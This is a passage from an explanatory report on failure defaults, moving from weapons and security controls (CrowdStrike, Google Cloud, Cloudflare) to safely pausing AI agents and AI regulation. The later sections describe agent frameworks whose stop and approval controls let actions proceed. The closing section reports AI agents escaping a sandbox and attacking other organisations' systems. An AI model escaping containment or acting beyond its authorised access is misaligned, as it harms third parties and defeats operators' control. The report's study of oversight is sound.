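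The 2012 version also required people to be at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version dropped this condition. A supervisor may now be far away and may have no way to stop the weapon if the link fails. Designers have to decide in advance whether the weapon should hold fire or continue when that happens.

These rules may already have changed. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

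### Can anyone supervise a four-second decision?

The main objection to exempting local defence is that human supervision at such speeds is only nominal. The first missile that hit Stark covered about 42 kilometres in roughly two minutes, or 350 metres a second. If a gun can hit such a missile from 1,500 metres away, its supervisor has about four seconds to notice a mistake, decide and press a button. Hawley writes that officials have often considered the requirement for human control met if "a warm body" was at the control station. In his experience, people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, so an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

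Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the directive more broadly, calling it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons.

Hawley himself accepts the objection that requiring approval for each shot would make the defence fail in the attacks it is meant to stop. Operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, so he supports a high degree of automation for such attacks. Supervisors can also do much of their work before an attack, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, where it may fire and at what kinds of object.

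The reply is convincing for a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects coming straight at the ship, if friendly aircraft keep away. It is much weaker for a Patriot battery under busy air routes, where it is hard to tell one object from another. After 2003 the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, particularly when events didn't follow the test script.

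The cases show that sensing and warning can continue while a weapon is on hold. Stark's radar tracked the Mirage for 11 minutes, and Patriot kept reporting targets, including a false one, while its launchers were in standby. But making the weapon ready to fire again takes time. Stark's crew couldn't do it in the two minutes they had left, and Patriot crews waiting for Air Force approval would often have been too late. Inquiries usually follow a disaster, so these cases can't show how often a hold has spared a friendly aircraft without causing harm.

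## Should a security control fail open or closed?

Designers of security controls have to decide in advance what happens when a control breaks. A control that fails open lets everything through, and one that fails closed blocks everything. The crew of an air-defence battery faces a similar decision about whether the system will fire if nobody acts.

Electric door locks can fail open or closed. A magnetic lock holds the door shut only while current flows, so a power cut unlocks it. Other locks need current to release, so a power cut leaves the door locked. People must always be able to get out through a fire exit, but the owner may still want to keep strangers from getting in. A mechanical push bar on the inside meets both needs because it opens the door even while the outside stays locked.

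Honest people and intruders are harder to separate on a network, because they arrive from the same side. A firewall filters traffic, and if it crashes, it normally passes nothing. Some models have a relay that joins the two cables directly when the power fails, so traffic continues unfiltered. Email can wait, so if its malware scanner fails, the mail server can queue messages until the scanner works again. Hardly anyone will notice a delay of an hour or so.

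### Between open and closed

Web traffic can't be held for later the way email can, but designers can still keep a web filter from failing fully open or fully closed. If a new set of rules is faulty, the filter can keep using the last set that worked. It can also fall back on a smaller set simple enough to trust, such as a list of known hostile addresses. Or it can serve ordinary requests and refuse only those that could do serious harm.

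Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 requests an hour, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter normally sorts them perfectly. The filter breaks for an hour. Its last good rules would still catch 98% of the malicious requests, and a short emergency list would catch 70%. Logins and payments make up 5% of legitimate requests and 60% of malicious ones.

| What the shop does | Honest requests blocked | Malicious requests passed |
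|---|---|---|
| Fails closed | 99,000 | 0 |
| Fails open | 0 | 1,000 |
| Keeps the last good rules | 0 | 20 |
| Uses the short list | 0 | 300 |
| Blocks only logins and payments | 4,950 | 400 |

Keeping the last good rules works best here, but only if the new rules caused the fault. If the program that reads the rules has crashed, it can't read the old ones either. Blocking logins and payments may also be better than it looks, because the 400 malicious requests that get through can't use a stolen password or card.

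Rules gradually become less useful as they age. If the share of attacks they detect falls by 1% a day, rules that are three hours out of date work almost as well as new ones, but rules that are a month out of date miss about a quarter of attacks.

### Static stability

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the same idea to whole services and calls it static stability. *Static stability using Availability Zones* divides a service into a control plane, which makes changes such as starting a new virtual server, and a data plane, which does the daily work, such as carrying traffic to running servers. In a statically stable design, the data plane keeps its own copy of the settings it needs, so it continues to work when the control plane is down, as existing servers did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

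The spare capacity must also already be running, because starting more would require the control plane. AWS spreads a typical service over three zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power, and loads each to about two-thirds of its tested capacity. If one zone fails, the other two can carry the full load. With *n* zones, surviving the loss of one takes 1/(*n* − 1) more capacity than the load requires, or 100% more for two zones, 50% for three and 33% for four. Starting replacements only after a failure would be cheaper, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that this approach is less effective in a large outage, when the management system may be down and the remaining zones may be short of capacity.

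Static stability preserves the protection a service had at the moment of failure. AWS notes that during a failure, a physical server may not receive a new security group rule, which is a firewall rule for virtual servers. An administrator trying to shut out an intruder would then have to wait, and the intruder could keep using any access the old rules allowed.

### The update that crashed 8 million computers

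CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells software called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can detect and block almost anything, but if it crashes, the whole computer crashes too. CrowdStrike frequently updates this part of Falcon with files of new detection rules.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field. The software read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

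CIO Dive reports that more than 8 million machines crashed and failed to restart, including some at airlines, hospitals and emergency services. The control had failed closed in a way nobody had chosen, by stopping the computers it was protecting. If Falcon had skipped the rule it couldn't read, those computers would have lost a little protection against one family of attack techniques and kept the rest.

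CrowdStrike has since added a check that prevents the software from reading past the end of the list. It also includes a non-wildcard test for every field, releases new rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Microsoft (2024) announced that all updates from its security partners must be released gradually and monitored. It has also built Quick Machine Recovery, which downloads a fix when many computers fail to start. However, administrators have to switch it on for the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, according to Microsoft's *When threats rise, Windows security matters*.

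The largest change, which lets security software run outside the Windows kernel, is still unfinished. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview in July 2025. If a security program outside the kernel crashes, Windows can restart it without restarting the computer. This effectively replaces failing closed with failing open, because the computer runs without that protection until the program restarts.

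Attackers would then have more to gain from crashing the security program. Experts warned CIO Dive that outside the kernel, malware has the same privileges as the software meant to stop it. The security software may also detect a malicious process only after it has started, which could be too late. Ransomware gangs already use tools that disable security products. The redesign was still at an early stage when CIO Dive reported on it, and Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some software to stay in the kernel. That seems a sensible compromise if the part that stays is small and rarely changes.

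### Google's request checker

Service Control, a Google Cloud program, checks that each request to Google Cloud's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on Service Control's failure on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new kind of quota check. It rolled out the code region by region, but the rollout never triggered the faulty part. Then somebody added a policy with blank fields, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. The blanks made Service Control crash repeatedly in every region.

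External requests failed with a service-unavailable error, so the control had failed closed. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, Google reported that the failure didn't directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, as expected of a statically stable design.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because Google's status page had gone down too.

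Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts, make it fail open so that it could still serve requests when a check fails, and spread policy data gradually. The report doesn't specify which checks would fail open, and the risks differ. A quota check that fails open may let some customers use more than their share for a few hours, while an authorisation check that fails open may let strangers read customers' data. Splitting the program at least allows Google to treat the two checks differently.

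### Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters scores each request to indicate whether it came from a person or a bot. The filter relies on a file of features, which are the traits it looks for, and Cloudflare sends out a new file every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software crashed and returned errors for any traffic that depended on the filter. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected (Cloudflare, 2025).

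The older version treated a missing score as a very bad one. A separate value for "unknown" would have let each website's operators decide how to handle a missing score. The stall warning on Air France 447 had a similar defect.

Other Cloudflare products failed differently during the same outage. The login service for company applications refused new logins but left existing sessions running, and no one got in without a proper check. The email filter lost one source of information and caught less spam, but staff later reviewed the messages affected by some failed actions. Both outcomes are reasonable because an email that gets past the filter can still be moved or deleted, but a company can't undo the leak once an intruder has copied its files.

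Most traffic flowed again after about three hours, once engineers restored an older version of the file. If the software had automatically kept using the old file, the outage probably would not have happened.

A second outage on 5 December affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability and wanted to turn off an internal test tool that interfered. They used a kill switch that they had never tried on that type of rule, and it exposed an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and would probably let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed.

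Under the new procedures Cloudflare had adopted by spring 2026, described in *Code Orange*, its software first tries the last good settings. If it can't use them, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers have decided for that case. The bot filter fails open. Most new settings now go out gradually and roll back automatically if they cause errors.

| Incident | What happened to users | New default |
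|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | computers crashed | refuse to read missing values; release rules in stages |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | valid requests failed | fail open if a check breaks (promised) |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | most affected sites returned errors; some blocked real visitors | keep the last good file, then fail open |

In all three cases, the company was less careful with data than with code. It tested the code or released it gradually, but sent new rules and settings to customers almost at once. A faulty settings file can crash a program just as a bug in the code can, so settings need the same care.

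### Is failing open right for a control that stops attackers?

Failing open is riskier than it looks from these three failures, which were accidents. An attacker who can crash the filter, for instance with a malformed request, can choose when it fails, and all of his attacks may get through. If attacks arrived at random, few would coincide with the filter's rare failures.

For years, most web browsers failed open when they couldn't find out whether a website's certificate had been revoked. A certificate is a digital proof of identity, and its issuer can revoke it if someone steals its secret key. Browsers asked the issuer online whether a certificate was still valid, and most connected anyway if they got no answer. An attacker who could impersonate a bank on a café's wireless network could usually block that request too, so the check failed in the attack it was meant to stop. In 2012 Google's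 Chrome largely replaced the online check with a stored list of revoked certificates, which Google updates regularly. The list is incomplete, but an attacker can't remove it by blocking one message.

How often failures are deliberate therefore matters. Let *q* be the probability that a failure is deliberate. Let *B* be the loss if the control fails open with an attacker waiting, *b* the average loss from attacks that happen to arrive during an accidental failure, and *C* the cost of blocking everything until someone repairs the control. Failing closed is better when

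*qB* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *C*

which means *q* > (*C* − *b*)/(*B* − *b*), as long as *B* is greater than *b*.

For a shop with *C* = $50,000, *B* = $200,000 and *b* = $500, the threshold is about 25%, so its filter should fail open unless attackers cause at least a quarter of failures. For a payment system with *C* = $200,000, *B* = $10 million and *b* = $5,000, the threshold is 2%, so it should fail closed even if attackers cause just one failure in 50.

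This calculation is weak because *q* depends on whether the control fails open or closed. Once attackers learn that a control fails open, they have a reason to break it. Failing closed instead attracts people who want to take a service offline or demand money to leave it alone. Past accidents are therefore a poor guide to *q*, and designers should ask how easily an outsider could cause the failure.

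A security control's default response to failure has to be acceptable whether the failure is accidental or deliberate, because operators can't wait to find out which it is before responding. During an outage in November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a large attack because the errors came and went and the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time.

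Failing open is reasonable for quotas, spam and rough estimates such as bot scores, where mistakes are small or someone can correct them later. It is usually wrong for checks on who someone is and what they may do. Continuing to use old settings for a limited time is a good alternative to failing open or closed. Any control that fails open should raise an alarm and log what it let through, so that staff can check it afterwards.

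### Triggering a hold on purpose

An attacker may also want the whole system to enter a hold, either because the system is less well protected in a hold than in normal operation or because the attacker simply wants to stop it.

Computers often have a recovery mode that starts only essential software, which is useful for repairs. In July 2024, staff used such modes to delete CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the company's Falcon security software didn't load in them. But a computer that starts without its security software is also easier to attack. Some ransomware gangs have restarted victims' computers in this mode before encrypting their files.

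Spacecraft safe mode can have the same weakness. The Aerospace Corporation, which publishes SPARTA, warns about safe modes that bypass encryption. A designer might include a bypass so that controllers can still command a craft that has lost its keys. But the bypass would also let anyone with a suitable transmitter try to command the craft, and an attacker could deliberately trigger safe mode first. SPARTA's list of possible triggers includes another spacecraft manoeuvring close by. False telemetry could also lead controllers to take a harmful action.

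Robotaxis are much easier to stop. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a driverless car until somebody removed the cone. The car was right to stop, because it couldn't tell whether something was wrong with its view of the road. A protester with a cone can stop only one car at a time, but someone who could send a false stop command to a whole fleet might reproduce the effects of the San Francisco blackout.

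In 2017, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, which shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. They installed malware, later named Triton, that could have let them disable this protection. In August, some of the controllers found a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors and tripped, stopping the plant. This hold led to an investigation that exposed the intruders, who almost certainly hadn't intended to cause a shutdown.

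The controllers failed closed when they could no longer verify their own program. If they had failed open, the plant might have kept running with safety equipment that intruders could switch off. But the trip helped only because staff investigated it properly. According to later accounts, a controller had also tripped in June, and people had blamed an equipment fault. Staff are more likely to make this mistake at plants with frequent spurious trips, because another unexplained stop won't seem unusual.

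### How to protect a hold from attackers

A system should check who is sending commands in every mode, including those meant only for emergencies. The Aerospace Corporation recommends a "cyber-safe mode" for spacecraft, in which non-essential systems are off but authentication and encryption stay on. Designers can store spare cryptographic keys on board to reduce the risk of locking out legitimate operators. A physical switch can help protect machines on the ground. The controllers in the Triton attack had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

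Controllers also need a way to send those commands when their normal tools are down. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to repair it. The company has created backup access for 18 important services and tested it in an April 2026 drill with more than 200 staff. Attackers could also try to get in through each backup route, so it needs checks as strict as those on the main one.

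Protection must also survive a restart. The Aerospace Corporation wants cyber-safe mode software stored in memory that nobody can modify, so that a restart returns the craft to a known good state even after an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon loads early in start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. But if that part is faulty, the computer can crash every time it starts. One solution is for the computer to return to the last good rules after two or three failed starts, and to require a password or key before starting with no protection. Disk encryption already does some of this. It slowed many repairs in July 2024 because staff had to find a recovery key for each machine, but a thief would also have needed the key.

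A third defence is to require independent confirmation before a trip. If two sensors must agree, an attacker has to forge two signals instead of one to cause a false trip, but can prevent a real trip by silencing either sensor. With two-of-three voting, the attacker must interfere with two sensors to do either. This helps only if the sensors don't share a network or password, because otherwise one break-in gives the attacker all three. Confirmation also takes time, so it is better suited to holds that are themselves dangerous than to an emergency stop beside a person.

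Finally, designers can limit how many units fail at the same time. AWS updates the zones of a region on different days, and Cloudflare sends changes to its non-paying customers first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, roughly 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. But the other 99% would wait at least an hour for every new detection rule, including rules against attacks already under way. A company can shorten the wait for urgent rules, but Cloudflare's December outage began during such an urgent change.

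A limit on stop commands needs an exception for emergencies. A robotaxi company might let one command stop at most 20 cars and require a second person to approve anything larger, which would limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen password. But if intruders gained control of the cars themselves, the company would need to stop the entire fleet quickly. It should have two people on duty at all hours who can approve a full stop, and a way for them to send the command without using the compromised network.

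## What must keep running when an AI agent is paused mid-task?

An AI agent here is a language model that does a job by calling tools, which are programs that edit files, change databases or send messages. It has no body that could roll or fall when it is paused, but the changes it has made to other systems stay as they are.

An agent paused while moving money may have debited one account without yet crediting the other. If it has locked a file, nobody else can edit that file until someone releases the lock. Its passwords and access tokens still work, so a thief could use them. Other programs may be waiting for its answer while holding locks of their own. An agent paused during maintenance may have muted the alarms on the machines it was repairing, and they will stay muted unless someone turns them back on.

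The usual practice is to stop the agent and log the error. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on authorisation between agents, counts a correct stop as a failure of the whole system if it strands the user. This could happen to a traveller whose agent is stopped after paying for a flight but before finding a hotel.

### An orderly pause

The agent first stops accepting new work and starting queued actions. It then finishes or undoes the current step, whichever leaves less risk. If it has sent a payment request and received no answer, it can't tell whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that agents run on, blocks automatic retries in such cases until there is enough evidence of what happened.

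Next the agent saves its state, which should include finished and unfinished actions, the locks it holds and the programs waiting for it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a log that marks every action as complete or incomplete, and a map of task dependencies that the system uses to notify dependent tasks when a task fails. The agent can then release its locks, except any that protect a half-finished change.

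Withdrawing credentials comes after this, because an agent without them can't finish or undo anything. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that the token authorising an action should also authorise undoing it, so that a remote agent can clean up by itself. *Agent libOS* would require separate authorisation to undo an action. The first approach is faster, but tokens that work without an online check are hard to revoke quickly. A reasonable compromise is to let the token authorise simple reversals, such as cancelling a booking made with it, but require fresh approval for anything that deletes data or moves money.

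Before the agent stops, a person or a simpler program has to take over any duties that can't wait, such as watching for intruders or answering urgent messages. Logs and alarms should run outside the agent throughout, with their own credentials, because a fault in the agent could otherwise stop them. One alarm should go off if the pause lasts too long.

Pausing this way takes time, so operators also need an immediate stop for cases such as an agent deleting the wrong files. An immediate stop may leave a step half-finished, but that is less harmful than letting the agent continue. A robot's category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors at once, involves a similar tradeoff because it wears the brakes.

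An agent can also pause only part of its work. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests cutting off a failing tool automatically, for example when half the calls in a 60-second window fail, and testing it again every 30 seconds. In the meantime, the agent can use another tool or hand the work to a person. AWS also advises telling users when quality has dropped, so they don't mistake a degraded answer for a normal one.

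### Does "stop" stop the agent?

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, the programs that run an agent's tool calls. In all six, an action already under way could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so they measured only the frameworks.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. When an agent requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. Khan then ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request went ahead, but none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. The pause therefore took effect only at the end of the current step.

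Some of this may be deliberate, since an approval request for one action doesn't have to stop everything else. But an operator who clicks "reject" may assume that nothing has happened. When Khan connected real models to the frameworks, actions ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Those tasks were written to make this possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear.

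Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and blocks repeats and anything that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every violation found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per change. But it works only if no action can bypass it, and it doesn't repair a multi-part change that is only partly complete. For example, if it blocks the credit after the debit has gone through, the money is still missing.

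### Why restoring a saved agent can repeat its work

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that the system can return to. An agent has two states to save. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the outside world. Software can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting off the end of its text record, but its changes to the outside world may be impossible to reverse.

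Restoring an agent from a checkpoint alone is dangerous because the agent forgets what it did after the checkpoint and may repeat it. In a small test reported in *ACRFence* (2026), restoring an agent duplicated an irreversible action in all 10 trials, while 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

Restoring only the files can leave a running program using settings that its file no longer contains. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some coding agents undo their edits with Git, a program that keeps old versions of files, but leave running programs as they were. DeltaBox saves files and running programs together. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's record along with its environment, but keeps notes from the abandoned attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

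The best protection against accidental repetition is to make repetition harmless. Setting a customer's credit limit to $500 has the same result whether an agent does it once or five times, but adding $500 to the limit raises it each time. For actions like adding, the agent can attach a unique number to each request, and the receiving system ignores any request whose number it has already processed. *Atomix* (2026) builds such numbers into its records of tool calls. Another method, which *Resume Means Resume* (2026) attributes to a system called Crab, gives a restored agent the saved answers to its earlier requests instead of sending the requests again.

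### Sagas

When an agent can't reverse an action's effects on the outside world, it may be able to compensate for them with another action. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in *SAGAS* (1987) for databases, where one long operation could delay many short ones. They split the long operation into a sequence of smaller transactions so that other work could run between them. The database guaranteed that either all of these transactions finished or compensating transactions made up for the part already done.

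If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the steps, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are their compensations, and step 4 fails, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

Steps should be undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has created a customer account and then placed an order under it must cancel the order before deleting the account.

A compensation rarely restores the exact earlier state. Cancelling a flight may cost a fee, and somebody else may have been turned away while the agent held the seat. Compensations can also fail, so in any saga there must be a person to contact when one does. Language-model agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write the whole list of compensations beforehand.

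### How well can language-model agents undo their work?

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. For each operation, the system records the inputs, outputs and reasoning, which other operations depend on it, and how to compensate for it. Separate checking agents, each with a short text record, verify the results. If a check fails, the system cancels the affected steps and replans only that part.

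Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four scheduling puzzles. In one, a driver has to collect wedding guests from an airport when an accident triples travel times at 1:00 p.m. The model DeepSeek R1, working alone, made a new plan that had the driver leaving for the airport at 1:05, although the original schedule had him there by 12:40. Mistakes like this are a good reason to keep the log outside the model, where the model can't rewrite it. The puzzles provide little evidence about undoing real actions, since nothing was booked or changed, and Chang and Geng give no success rates.

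Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved most of the recovery from the language model to ordinary software, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative tool and, if neither works, runs the compensations in reverse order. It then reports what happened to the agent. The language model still helps find alternatives, and helps choose compensations if developers haven't listed them.

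Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose instructions explained how to recover, and SagaLLM. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks that included failures the instructions didn't mention.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
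| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third booking fails and the agent must cancel the first two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The booking task most resembles a pause halfway through a job, but it provides the weakest evidence. If RAC and SagaLLM each had a 50% chance of success per run, RAC would still score higher in about a third of three-run comparisons. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed every time. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so its scores may not reflect the original design.

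The harm from failed recovery is clearer. With no spending limit on the second task, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without recovering. A limit on repeated resets would help here as much as it does on a satellite.

A test can hide stranded users if it also counts handing a customer to a human as success. On a set of phone-support tasks with this rule, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the jobs. RAC completed 99%, using about 75% more text.

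*POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, which repairs faults in small batches. It takes a checkpoint before each batch and keeps a stack of executed actions. A severity score then determines whether the changes are kept or an "undo agent" reverses them. Small batches are sensible for any agent that may need to be paused, because they leave less to finish or undo.

### What can't be undone

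An agent can't make people forget a message they have read, and a backup of the message doesn't help. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must already have permission to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes.

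| Class | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | reading a database row | 333 |
| Restorable | saving a version of some code in Git | 31 |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | creating a database table | 18 |
| Hard to recover | closing a browser | 39 |
| Irreversible | sending a message to outsiders | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the figures count kinds of tool, not how often agents use them. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with only 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than labeled. The exact share is uncertain, but it is clearly a bad assumption that every action can be rolled back.

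Restoring a saved state perfectly can still erase work that others have done since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's change. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began. An undo therefore has to check for later work, particularly after a long pause.

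Waghmare and Sufi class an unrecognised tool as irreversible, whereas RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues admit is a simplification. RAC's default is wrong for a paused agent, because the rollback report could look complete while the most serious change remained in place.

Undoing external effects is also the rarest kind of rollback in the systems that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed. Most of these systems don't record which decisions followed from a piece of bad information, so nobody could list what needs repair.

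### Forty servers, paused after 17

Suppose an agent is repairing a known flaw on 40 web servers. It takes each server out of service, installs the update, restarts and tests the server, and returns it to service, which takes six minutes per server. At 8 p.m. an engineer notices that the agent has skipped the test on two servers and pauses it. The agent is halfway through the 18th server, so it restores the old version there. Seventeen servers now have the update and 23 are still exposed.

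The rest of the team returns at 8 a.m. The assumed chance of a break-in is 0.1% per hour for each exposed server. The engineer has four main options.

| Option | Exposed server-hours by 8 a.m. | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | 23 × 12 = 276 | 24% |
| Undo the 17 updates, at two minutes each | 475 | 38% |
| Finish with a simple script, after an hour of checking it | 51 | 5% |
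| Freeze, but take 20 exposed servers out of service overnight | 3 × 12 = 36 | 4% |

Freezing the agent is a fairly poor choice because its work was itself protective. Undoing that work is worse because it puts 17 repaired servers back at risk. If each reversal works 99% of the time, there is also a 16% chance that at least one fails and leaves a server in an unknown condition.

Removing the update makes sense only if the update does more harm than the flaw. If a break-in costs $50,000, an exposed server loses an average of $50 an hour, so the engineer should remove the update if it causes more than $50 of damage per server per hour, for instance by losing orders. Running the script would then be a mistake too, because it would spread the bad update to the other 23 servers.

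Here the agent is at fault, and the update seems sound. A script can act as a backup controller by installing the same update on a fixed list of servers, testing each one and stopping at the first failure. It can't deviate from those steps, which is an advantage tonight. It should first run the tests that the agent skipped on two servers.

The last option works only if 20 servers can carry the night's traffic, and it combines well with the script. The engineer immediately takes 20 exposed servers out of service, leaving 17 repaired and three exposed ones running. An hour later, the script repairs three of the idle servers, and each replaces an exposed one as soon as it is ready. Total exposure falls to 3.6 server-hours, and the script can then repair the rest without any public traffic reaching them. The percentages depend on the assumed 0.1%, but the ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure.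 Break-ins also wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who finds one exposed server will probably try the others.

Somebody still has to watch the exposed servers, which was partly the agent's job before the pause. Suppose the agent had muted the alarms on all 40 servers to avoid false alerts during restarts, and was checking the logs of the 23 unrepaired ones every ten minutes for signs of an attack. The alarms have to be turned back on as part of the pause. A scheduled program with permission only to read logs can take over the checks and alert the engineer on duty, who needs a list of the unrepaired servers and the authority to disconnect any of them. The company's firewall can also block known forms of the attack, though it may miss new ones.

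The agent's installation credentials should stay withdrawn all night. The agent can return later through a limited trial, as other machines do after a hold.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an orderly pause. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is better than only requiring an off switch, but the Act doesn't define a safe state, so it's unclear whether 23 exposed servers would count as one.

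Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose another method. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, which would help reconstruct what a paused agent had done.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Many software agents will fall outside both groups, probably including one that updates an online shop's servers. The rules would cover an agent that serves as a safety component in a power grid.

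California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt more directly with the harm a shutdown can do. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause covered whole models, which developers pause for different reasons than they pause a single agent mid-task. It also would have required developers only to consider the disruption, not to arrange for anything to take over the model's work.

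In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding advice for factories and utilities, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in decisions and to build in fail-safes, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. A water company following this advice would ensure that its pumps can run without the agent and that staff still know how to run them.

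## What did AI laboratories keep running when they paused models in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work on new models after agents they were training or testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Pausing a model is more complicated for a laboratory than pausing one agent mid-task is for a company, because the laboratory runs the same model in training, in tests and in its own staff's tools, and must decide separately whether to pause each use.

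A stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, so these holds have no battery to run down. The laboratory still has to guard the stored copy, because a thief could run it without the laboratory's safeguards.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026). When it found out, on 20 July, it shut down the container service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports.

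*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, describes the company's pause. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

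OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In RL, a model learns by trial and error to earn a score. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It thought Astra, an upcoming model, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules.

The table includes the September pause, which was wider.

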